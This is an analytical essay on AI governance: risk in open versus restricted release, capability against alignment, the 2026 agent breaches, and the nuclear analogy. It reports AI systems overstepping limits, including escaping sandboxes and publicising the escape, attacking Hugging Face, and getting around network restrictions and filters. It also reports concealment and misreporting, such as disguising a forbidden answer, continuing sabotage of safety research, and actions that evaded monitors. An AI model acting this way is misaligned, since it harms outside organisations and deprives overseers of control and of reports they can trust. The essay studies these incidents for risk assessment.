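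These controls are likely to work best on the newest capabilities, which need the most computing. A bomb needs about as much uranium as it did decades ago, but the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Bernardi and colleagues argue that rules aimed at a fixed level of capability would cover more and more small developers, and perhaps eventually individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. Rules that apply only to the most capable models of the day would stay manageable but would not cover older capabilities that had already spread.

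Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued in 2025 that trying to stop the spread of AI capabilities was the wrong approach to misuse. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", which society can use to prepare. Controls on chips and models may still help lengthen the buffer.

Bernardi and colleagues describe three ways to prepare. Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords. The company can make it harder to find its employees' names and addresses (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails and limit who can open sensitive files (defence), and plan how to reduce the damage if criminals still get in (remedy). If each of the three halves the remaining expected damage, together they cut it to an eighth, even though the criminals'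 AI is as good as before. Bernardi and colleagues present these categories as a way of thinking about the problem and do not claim that particular measures work.

A buffer of four to seven months is enough for some defences and much too short for others. A software company can repair a flaw in days. Covid-19 vaccines were among the fastest ever made, but the first still took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation. Replacing a hospital's old equipment can take years. Preparation for slow defences has to begin before any AI model has the dangerous ability, which means acting on a forecast.

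The buffer is also shorter in practice if nobody notices when it starts. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may not discover every dangerous ability of a model before releasing it, and suggest that governments set up ways for leading companies to share what they find. Nielsen argues that markets provide too little protection, because a company that pays for safety gets only part of the benefit. He suggests a tax on the harm AI companies cause, including harm from the open models they release.

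Superior models can help with defence only while their developers stay ahead. If a task has a ceiling, beyond which a better model makes no practical difference, the leading developers will reach it first and others will catch up. Even then, Pilz and colleagues note, a leading company could run more copies of its model than an attacker could. If attackers still have the advantage, the head start delays the harm but does not prevent it.

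### The case for open release

Restricting a model also has drawbacks. Bernardi and colleagues list several benefits of open release. Outside researchers can examine a model in ways its developer might not allow, and may find faults the developer missed or had reason to hide. Other companies can build on it without depending on a competitor, which encourages innovation and makes it harder for a few companies to control the market. More people also get a say in how AI is used.

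Open models also help defenders. A small security firm that is not on a developer's list of approved customers can run one on its own computers, without a filter that refuses legitimate work. The many-holders formula applies to defenders too. If each of 10,000 users has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding and reporting an important flaw, at least one almost certainly will. This helps more when one discovery can protect everyone, which is often possible in software but rarely in biology.

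A few holders can be as dangerous as many if each is more likely to cause a catastrophe, which strengthens the argument about concentrated power. Ten holders who each have a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe are as dangerous as 10,000 who each have a 1 in 100,000 chance. Governments and companies in a race may well be in the first group. Bostrom describes a second kind of vulnerability, in which a technology gives powerful actors strong reasons to cause destruction, for example because whoever strikes first in a nuclear war would win. Keeping the technology from individuals would not prevent that destruction.

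People have already used open models to make child sexual abuse images and fake sexual images of real people without their consent. Safeguards offer little protection, because even a small team can remove many of them cheaply once it has the model.

The balance between the benefits and risks of releasing an open model depends on its capabilities. If it is no more dangerous than a model people can already download, it gives few more people access to dangerous capabilities, and banning it would sacrifice its benefits for little extra safety. The risk comes mainly from the first open model to reach each new level of capability. For cyber capabilities, a developer could delay that release until the most widely used software had been fixed. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, the delay might have to last until there were defences against diseases nobody had yet seen.

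## Do more capable AI systems fail less often, or more harmfully?

An AI model can do harm that nobody asked for, for instance by breaking a restriction to finish its task. A more capable model may do this less often and still pose more risk. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was the best-aligned it had released, meaning that it came closest to behaving as its developers intended. Anthropic also believed that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

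Anthropic explained this by comparing the model to a mountaineering guide. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs in more dangerous places, so they may be in more danger overall.

Anthropic gave three reasons why the same might be true of AI. A more capable model can do more damage when it does act badly. It often solves problems in ways users find hard to follow, so they are less likely to notice a mistake. And because it is usually reliable, people give it more access and watch it less.

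Risk can grow even when a model fails less often. Suppose a new model fails a tenth as often per task as the old one, but people give it ten times as many tasks and each failure does twenty times as much harm. The number of failures stays the same, but the total harm is twenty times greater.

| | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 times as many |
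| Chance of a harmful failure per task | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | a tenth |
| Number of failures | 100 | 100 | none |
| Cost of each failure | $100 | $2,000 | 20 times as much |
| Total expected harm | $10,000 | $200,000 | 20 times as much |
| Expected harm per task | $0.10 | $0.20 | twice as much |

The lower failure rate only cancels out the extra use. To keep the total at $10,000, the new model would have to fail 200 times less often than the old one. Harm per dollar of benefit could still fall, because harder tasks are usually worth more. If each of the new model's tasks were worth five times as much, harm per dollar of benefit would drop by 60 per cent.

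Anthropic has not published the figures needed for this calculation for Mythos Preview. The example also shows that some of the added risk comes from how people use a model. If people gave the new model only the old tasks, with the same access and supervision, its lower failure rate would probably reduce the risk.

### What the early versions did

Anthropic's worry came from a few dozen significant incidents its staff saw while using Mythos Preview internally, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. It did both, and then, without being asked, published details of its escape on several public websites. When another researcher asked it to stop one evaluation that was no longer useful, it stopped similar evaluations for every user, despite warnings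 to be careful.

In rarer cases, the model tried to hide what it had done. It once came across the answer to a question by a forbidden method, worked out its own answer, and reasoned that its final answer should not look too accurate. Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts of coding sessions, and none with the final version of the model. That is reassuring, but the rate may not be zero. Even if a company found no cover-ups in a million transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three in a million.

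Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had no hidden goal and was trying to complete its users' tasks, but by unacceptable means. Unlike a model with a hidden goal, which might cause trouble during any task, a model that takes reckless shortcuts is most dangerous when a task is hard and a restriction stands in the way. That danger might grow because people increasingly use the best models for hard tasks.

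The tests Anthropic ran during training had not shown how serious the behaviour could be. They did not reproduce long sessions on networked computers, where most of the trouble occurred. Anthropic had also added a 24-hour testing period before staff could use Mythos Preview as an agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The testers found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Mythos Preview looked safer than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on every test of the model's decisions alone.

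However, the model did worse than Opus 4.6 on one test. When outside evaluators started it partway through a session in which it appeared to have been sabotaging safety research, it continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for Opus 4.6. A model can therefore behave better on average but worse in a particular situation, and an overall score would not show this.

### From "very low" to "low"

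Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) divides the danger into how often a model attempts something harmful and how often those attempts succeed. Capability mostly affects the second. Suppose that in a million tasks, an older model makes ten harmful attempts and one succeeds, while a newer model makes five and two succeed. The newer model does harm twice as often despite making half as many attempts, because each attempt is four times as likely to succeed.

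Anthropic does not publish a probability for either part. It sums up its judgement in a few words, which have changed over the year:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Anthropic's description of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June | Mythos 5 | Very low |
| June | Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
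| July | Opus 5 | Very low |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Low rather than very low |

These descriptions are too coarse to show a precise trend. The February description covered only sabotage by the model, which is a slightly different question. For Mythos 5, Anthropic first wrote "low" in the summary of its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, and corrected it to "very low" two weeks later. The risk could also rise a lot and still count as "very low". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* quotes a fuller version of the July judgement, which adds that the risk was higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.

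In July Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 described the model as the company's most aligned so far on its automated tests of behaviour. When Anthropic monitored internal use, it found that in fewer than 0.01 per cent of responses the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. The rate for Mythos 5 was comparable. At that rate, a company that generates 100 million responses could still have up to 10,000 such attempts, most of them probably minor.

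In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the risk rating to "low". On the same tests, this model behaved slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5, and its workarounds again appeared in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. That figure is an upper limit, so the true rate could have risen or fallen considerably while staying below it. Anthropic said it changed the rating because it had become less certain after companies disclosed that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The earlier models may therefore have been riskier than their ratings suggested, and the September rating may partly be a correction.

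Anthropic had based its confidence partly on experience with previous models. It reasoned that if those models had been pursuing dangerous goals, someone would have seen warning signs, because the models lacked the skill to hide such goals across so much use. A new model made in much the same way would probably not have such goals either. But Anthropic gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability was larger than usual. The argument also gets weaker as models become better at hiding what they do, and Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing a secret side task undetected.

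Outside critics have doubted these judgements for related reasons. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post about a model released shortly before Mythos 5, argues that monitors can't catch reasoning a model never writes down, and that Anthropic underestimates how often a model recognises a test. It adds that most of the models used as evaluators come from the same family as Opus 4.8, so they may share its blind spots. The post claims that some of Anthropic's conclusions are more confident than its methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Anthropic's own evidence supports the concern about models recognising tests, since it found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main set of tests.

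Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that alignment methods are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk keeps rising even though no disaster has happened. Anthropic's descriptions fit that view, but they are one company's judgements of its own models. Comparing many models from different developers would better show whether more capable ones behave more safely.

### Does capability predict safe behaviour?

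In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety tests rose with general capability, so a company could present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety. They called this "safetywashing". Most of those tests asked models questions. The link with capability is much less clear in newer tests, which have models act as agents.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured models' capability with two knowledge tests, one covering many school and university subjects and the other graduate-level science. It then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on several kinds of behaviour. A rank correlation of +1 means that the two rankings are identical, −1 that they are opposite, and 0 that they have no consistent relation.

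| Behaviour | Models from 2024–25 | Enlarged group | Average within developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.45 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) | −0.14 |
| Not giving harmful help when users try to trick the model | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) | +0.26 |
| Completing customer-service tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | not tested | not tested |

In the first, small group of models, the more capable ones were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information. The correlation weakened when the researchers added more models, and among the 19 new ones it was +0.07. The 95 per cent interval for the change between the two groups ran from −0.25 to +0.78, so chance might explain the difference. The evidence doesn't show that capability was linked to these behaviours, or that any such link has disappeared in newer models.

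The developer seemed to matter more than capability. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or a leak in 85 per cent of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1 per cent. After the researchers controlled for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the blackmail and leaking results, and more than half in the tests with trick requests. These shares are uncertain because there were only a few models per developer, but they suggest that a company's training methods can make equally capable models behave very differently.

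Other studies give a mixed picture. PropensityBench, which tests whether models use forbidden tools under pressure, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and behaviour. A study of agents that operate phones found a correlation of 0.24. If these are ordinary correlations, capability would explain about 1 per cent of the variation in the first study and 6 per cent in the second. LPS-Bench, which tests whether agents notice dangers when planning long computer tasks, found that more capable models were safer. SABER found that models that carry out tasks better can do more harm.

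### Why the studies disagree

A model can look safe because it lacks the ability to complete harmful tasks. In a hypothetical example, a weak model attempts 60 per cent of harmful requests but completes only a fifth of those, so it does harm in 12 per cent of cases. A stronger model attempts 20 per cent and completes nine-tenths of those, so it does harm in 18 per cent. The weak model ranks as safer if a test counts completed harm, but as much less safe if the test counts attempts.

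Wang and colleagues found this problem in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. Its main score counts a failed attempt as safe. Of the 18 models they could compare, the safest by this score was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that got 30 per cent on the graduate-level science test, where guessing would get 25. The score alone can't show how often the model refused a task and how often it was unable to do it.

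A scoring rule can also reward a model for being indiscriminate. R-Judge asks models to read records of what agents did and label each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a model that calls everything unsafe scores

2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that labelled every record unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent.

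Small samples can also make correlations unreliable. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between scores on two of the safety tests, suggesting that models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew groups of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

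The studies also use different definitions of capability. Knowledge of graduate-level chemistry is only loosely related to the ability to work through a long task on a computer, and the second probably matters more for the damage an agent can do. The original group in the audit dates from 2024 and 2025, before models could take over whole company networks in tests. If a new kind of failure appears only above that level, the audit could not have found it.

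These correlations mostly concern how often models misbehave, while the Mythos finding depends just as much on how much harm each failure does and how widely people use the model. Risk could therefore rise even if capability and good behaviour were strongly linked. The results do count against the hope that models will become safe just by becoming more capable.

### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills, and between 11 and 13 July some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. In a report published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought the attackers were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored,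 rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly, the earliest in April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

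The same month, OpenAI reported that an agent in training had got past a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot, one of several events that led the company to pause some of its work. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, Help Net Security described the model as better at finding software flaws and less prone to breaking out of its test environment. If that holds up in use, failures have become rarer again, but each could now do more damage.

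AISI used a simulation to test whether models would carry out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust, when nobody had asked for one and the targets were off limits. An early version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had turned off OpenAI's cyber filters for Astra, so the figure does not measure how often customers would see this behaviour in the released model.

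### Capability, propensity and faulty tests

Astra completed the forbidden attack 4.6 times as often as the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was not necessarily 4.6 times as likely to attempt it. If both models tried in 30 per cent of runs, and Sol succeeded in 21 per cent of its attempts and Astra in 97 per cent, they would complete the attack in 6.3 and 29 per cent of runs. The whole difference would then come from capability. The completion rates would be the same if both models succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts, but Sol tried in 10.5 per cent of runs and Astra in 48.7 per cent. In that case, the whole difference would come from propensity, which is how often a system takes a harmful or unauthorised action when it is able to.

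Capability probably explains a good part of this behaviour. Astra had also captured AISI's Zero Energy network, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But capability can't explain all of the behaviour, because a model that always stayed within the limits of its task would have scored zero however skilled it was.

Faulty test set-ups were clearly a cause of Anthropic's breaches, since sealed-off tests would not have harmed any outside organisation. Those breaches are harder to read as evidence of propensity, because a model told to attack a practice target may assume that everything it can reach is part of the exercise. At Hugging Face, the agents also broke the isolation meant to keep them apart, which makes it harder to explain the attack as a simple misunderstanding. In AISI's simulation, the models went beyond their task even though there was no leak.

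The blame for a breach cannot sensibly be divided into percentages, because a breach happens only when all its causes are present. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of tests have a gap in their defences, that a model tries to go through a gap 5 per cent of the time, and that 40 per cent of its attempts succeed. The chance of a breach is then 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.2 per cent per test. Removing any one of the three causes would prevent every breach, so each is in a sense responsible for all of them.

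A test set-up is the easiest of the three to repair. Companies can disconnect a test from the internet and check that they have done so. But customers often buy agents to work on the internet, with access to email, code and payments. In the example, an agent that always has a way out causes a breach in 2 per cent of runs, ten times as often. Better test set-ups would prevent many incidents like those of July 2026, but would do much less to protect people who use the same models for ordinary work.

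### Incidents without a denominator

A handful of serious breaches became public in 2026, but we can't tell from the number of incidents alone whether AI agents are getting more dangerous. We would also need to know how many times agents ran with a way to reach outside systems, and nobody has published that figure. Airlines can report fatal accidents per million flights because somebody counts the flights.

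Incident counts don't show whether AI systems are failing more often unless the number of runs is also known. Suppose a company finds one incident in a million runs in the first year and five in 20 million runs in the second. The number of incidents has risen fivefold, but the rate has fallen from 1 to 0.25 per million. If there had been only 2 million runs in the second year, the rate would have risen to 2.5 per million.

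The number of incidents is also unreliable. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed breaches that had begun in April, so a count made in June would have missed them, and one made today may be missing others. Companies probably looked harder for incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. If the company in the example overlooked four out of five incidents in its first year, the true number did not rise.

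It is also unclear what to count. The attack on Hugging Face could be counted as one incident or 700. Fifty-eight per cent of the agents joined in, which would be a striking rate if they had acted independently. But they were exchanging messages, so one agent's discovery could lead hundreds of others to act, and the 700 are much closer to a single case than to 700 separate ones. A count of incidents also gives the same weight to an agent that reads a file it shouldn't and one that breaks into a company.

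Anthropic reports workarounds as a share of completions. But a long task can involve hundreds of completions, so failures look rarer per completion than they would per task. If one completion in 10,000 contained a workaround and these were spread evenly, a task with 500 completions would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing at least one. As models take on longer tasks, that chance can rise even if the rate per completion stays the same.

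## Where does the nuclear comparison hold for AI, and where does it fail?

People compare AI with nuclear technology for several purposes. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some examine how scientists and governments handled nuclear technology in its first years. Others look at international bodies and treaties, domestic safety rules, or rivalry between states.

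The studies give similar reasons for the comparison. Both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have good and bad uses, matter to military power and could do harm on a global scale. The studies also largely agree on the differences. AI is software, it changes faster than nuclear technology, private companies lead its development, and outsiders find it hard to check what a developer is doing. There is also no agreement about AI's dangers like the one about nuclear weapons that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

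Hatz finds the comparison useful even where the technologies differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, and radical proposals from the 1940s make radical proposals for AI easier to discuss. It also provides warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead, so rivals may well reject an AI treaty that locks in one country's advantage. Toby Ord, in one of the 43 studies, notes that Soviet spies got past even the Manhattan Project's security, and concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope of keeping a secret lead.

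Her selection of studies probably favoured this finding. She left out works that discuss the comparison without examining a nuclear case or recommending anything for AI, so most of her authors already thought the comparison worth making. Her review shows what people use it for. How closely the technologies match depends on which part of the nuclear record one looks at:

| | Nuclear power | AI | Likeness |
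|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | Reactors several times larger than any in operation | Models with abilities nobody has managed before | Close |
| Last barrier | A sealed building | No settled equivalent | Weak |
| Learning from accidents | A few hundred reactors that run for decades | Vast use, but new models every few months | Partial |
| Waste | Spent fuel | Released models and insecure code | Loose |
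| Choke point | Uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips, but not finished models | Partial |
| Benefits | Electricity | Most kinds of work | Weak |

### Building beyond experience

American manufacturers went from reactors of about 200 megawatts to designs for 1,000-megawatt reactors before they had operated any of a size in between. AI capabilities are growing in a similar way, but faster. At the rate the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete grows fivefold in about 11 months. Megawatts and task lengths measure different things, but in both cases developers started on the next system before they had learned much from the last one.

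Nuclear engineers had better theory than AI developers have. They could calculate a large reactor's decay heat before building it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, and that calculations put the risk below this. AI developers can predict roughly how a larger model will score on tests, but not which dangerous abilities it will have.

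AI developers do have one advantage, because they can test a finished model before releasing it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could not melt a full-sized core to see what would happen and had to rely on tests with a much smaller mock-up.

AI developers may lose this advantage if AI systems take over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of copies of an AI researcher design their own successors and perhaps make a decade of progress in a year. They argue that nobody could run repeated large-scale tests of its later stages without risking disaster.

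### No settled containment

A reactor sends out electricity through wires and keeps its fuel inside a sealed building. An AI agent can do harm through the same channels it uses for useful work, such as a web browser or a command line. If a developer sealed the agent off completely, it could do little for customers.

During training and testing, developers confine agents in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment. But a sandbox is software, and AI models are becoming very good at finding flaws in software. In September 2026 OpenAI told teams of agents to try to break out of its sandboxes. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source components and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up, which let them escape, move between systems and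 reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

The AEC learned in the 1960s that a containment that seemed adequate for a small reactor might fail with a large one. Similarly, a sandbox that held one AI model may not hold the next. But molten fuel behaves the same way every year, so engineers can keep using what they learn about it, while a sandbox test is out of date once a more capable model exists.

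Developers therefore combine several weaker barriers, including refusals, filters, monitoring and the ability to shut a model down. These can fail together, as a reactor's backup generators can in a flood, because an agent that can escape its sandbox may also be able to evade the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

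### Accidents and waste

The world's reactors took more than sixty years to build up 15,000 reactor-years of experience. AI developers gain experience much faster. If people give a model a million tasks a day, a failure that happens once in a million tasks will occur about once a day. A developer can also replace a faulty model for all its customers at once, while reactor owners have to alter each plant separately.

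Experience with AI models doesn't stay relevant for long, whereas an improvement to a reactor may protect people for decades. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July 2026 that breaches had begun in April, and by then it had released Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Some lessons carry over to newer models, such as checking that a test really is cut off from the internet, but evidence about how one model behaves may not. Copies of a model also share its faults.

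The closest AI equivalents to nuclear waste are downloaded copies of open-weight models and the insecure code that AI models write and companies leave in use for years. Both can do harm long after people have benefited from them. The similarity mostly ends there. Spent fuel accumulates with every terawatt-hour and becomes less radioactive at a known rate, whereas a single released model can supply everyone, and its danger depends on what defenders do. Programmers can repair insecure code, and a model that finds flaws becomes less dangerous once people have fixed the flaws it can find. However, nobody can contain a released model the way they can contain spent fuel, because the copies are in too many places.

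### Uranium and chips

The nuclear industry has a natural point of control because nobody can make a bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes this dependence on physical inputs as the one important similarity for anyone hoping to control both technologies. Chip supply is also highly concentrated, since TSMC in Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from ASML in the Netherlands (AI Frontiers, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, 2025).

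Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking AI chips like uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names each buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where the buyer said they were. Chips also allow some controls that uranium doesn't. For example, a chip could estimate its location from the time signals take to reach it, and switch itself off if moved to the wrong country.

AI chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them to China. Developers also need fewer chips over time to reach a given level of capability, so inspectors who look only for sites as large as today's will eventually miss smaller ones that can produce equally capable systems.

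Finished models are almost entirely beyond this kind of control. A country that gives away 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, has 8 kilograms less, but a developer whose model is copied still has the model, and anyone with a copy can make more. Someone who steals a model also needs far fewer chips than its developer did. If the developer used 30,000 chips for 100 days to train a model that runs on 16, the thief needs only the 16 and avoids 3 million chip-days of training. Chip controls would still limit how many copies the thief could run at once, but they do little else about a released or stolen model. They work best at slowing the training of new models.

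Klyman and Piliero see another difference: nuclear work has a clear line between peaceful and military uses, and AI does not. They exaggerate how clear the nuclear line is. They write that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, yet Japan built its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to make reactor fuel. Enriching uranium for a power reactor also takes most of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb. Still, inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, while no measurement of an AI model would show whether someone will use it to repair a software flaw or to exploit one.

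### An IAEA for AI

In 2023 OpenAI suggested that AI might need an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Ian Stewart, 2023) objected that nobody had established a credible way for AI to destroy the world, and that states act together only after they agree on what the threat is. As Hatz notes, Stewart also argued that AI is digital, hard to detect and often in private hands. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) also rejected the IAEA as a model because nuclear technology and AI are so different.

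Stewart's first objection has weakened for lesser disasters, since tests in 2026 showed AI models taking over whole company networks. It still has force for the destruction of the world, which was his subject. History supports his point about agreement. The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force thirteen years later. Open-weight models match the best restricted ones within months, so a body that took 25 years to acquire its powers would be far too late for any particular AI capability.

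One study in Hatz's review is more hopeful. In it, Baker argues that checking an AI treaty could be no harder than some checks nuclear inspectors have managed, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. Checking chips would help enforce a limit on large training projects, but it would not help inspectors find a copied model.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues class AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies that can cause catastrophes. Their strategy relies on deterrence as well as controls on chips and models. Under "mutual assured destruction", nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the victim would strike back. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a parallel, "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals would sabotage a country's AI project if it tried to dominate them with superintelligent AI or risked losing control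 of it. They might begin with spying and secret interference, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this threat already exists, and that countries should make it more stable by agreeing on what each step means and allowing inspections.

The threat of sabotaging a rival's AI project is harder to use as a deterrent than the threat of nuclear retaliation. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but a country that wants to stop a dangerous AI project has to recognise it before it succeeds, when even the developer may not know what the model will be able to do. The country could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Sabotage also comes too late if the rival has finished the model and stored copies elsewhere.

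Iran is the closest real example, since the bombing of its enrichment plants in 2025 also ended inspectors' access to them. An attack on a data centre would probably soon end the inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues want.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject comparing AI to nuclear weapons, except for military AI. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, April 2025) argues that nuclear power is the better guide to accidents. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not reactors, because the harm from a reactor accident falls mainly on the country that has it. The public reacted so strongly to accidents that the nuclear power industry never reached its potential. Narayanan and Kapoor expect careless AI companies to suffer in a similar way. They point to self-driving cars, where Cruise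 lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, while the more cautious Waymo pulled ahead.

The argument works better for a car than for an agent with access to the internet. Hugging Face was not taking part in OpenAI's test when the agents attacked it, and The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of the harm did fall on OpenAI, which paused its training, but most of those organisations had no say in whether to take the risk.

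Narayanan and Kapoor recommend dealing with misuse through resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. An AI model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would put the main defences where attacks arrive, in email filters, secure browsers and checks on DNA orders. They oppose limiting who can have powerful AI because they think such limits are very hard to enforce, concentrate power in a few companies, and leave everyone exposed if that one barrier fails. They admit that releasing models openly builds resilience if AI is a normal technology, but would make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

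The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view that AI would change the job market slowly, but not their view of its dangers. He argued that AI gains abilities that surprise even its developers, and that this could justify extraordinary government action. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 Substack essay, concedes a similar point about jobs, then asks whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

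In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nuclear controls were enormously costly but could be enforced to some extent because enriched uranium is hard to replace. They say controls on AI would gain a few months at most, and governments would have to keep tightening them. The internet brought computer worms and tools that could search for flaws on a superhuman scale, and society dealt with both by improving its defences, without restricting who could use computers.

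That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the older tools found possible flaws and left people to build the attack, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra took over a protected test network from start to finish. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that governments have done little to protect them. They make a convincing case for building resilience, but it isn't reassuring when few have followed their advice.

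Those who favour delay and those who favour defences need each other more than they admit, because a delay helps only if people use it to build defences. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they think testing models before release could give defenders more time.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

A reactor's main product is electricity, which a country can also get from coal, gas or wind, so people can estimate what it would lose by giving up nuclear power. AI helps with so many kinds of work that nobody could make the same estimate for AI as a whole. But that breadth also lets a developer block help with dangerous virology while still allowing accounting and translation, whereas shutting down a dangerous reactor cuts off its electricity for every use.

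In comparing nuclear power and AI, Malcolm Murray draws attention to who bears the risk and who benefits. Nuclear power also distributed risks and benefits unevenly. Fukushima Daiichi supplied electricity to the Tokyo region. The towns around the plant received jobs and subsidies, but their residents lost their homes after the accident. Much of Chernobyl's fallout landed in Belarus, which had no nuclear power station. Spent fuel will still be dangerous after everyone who used the electricity has died.

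The law also moved some of the risk from companies to the public. In 1957 the US Congress limited liability for a reactor accident to $560 million, with the government paying $500 million of that. The AEC's study that year estimated worst-case property damage at $7 billion, so the law guaranteed victims at most 8 per cent of that amount. Supporters argued that no company would build a reactor without such a limit. Hatz reports that scholars now study nuclear liability rules as a model for AI disasters. Those rules usually hold the operator liable and require insurance, which would help victims of an AI disaster, but a cap would leave the public with the largest losses.

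AI's benefits are probably spread more widely than those of any one reactor, since hundreds of millions of people use it. Its risks are also spread more widely. People who live near a reactor know it is there, and a government can plan their evacuation and compensate them in advance. But nobody can identify the people at risk from an AI model by where they live.

### Do developers slow down when safeguards lag?

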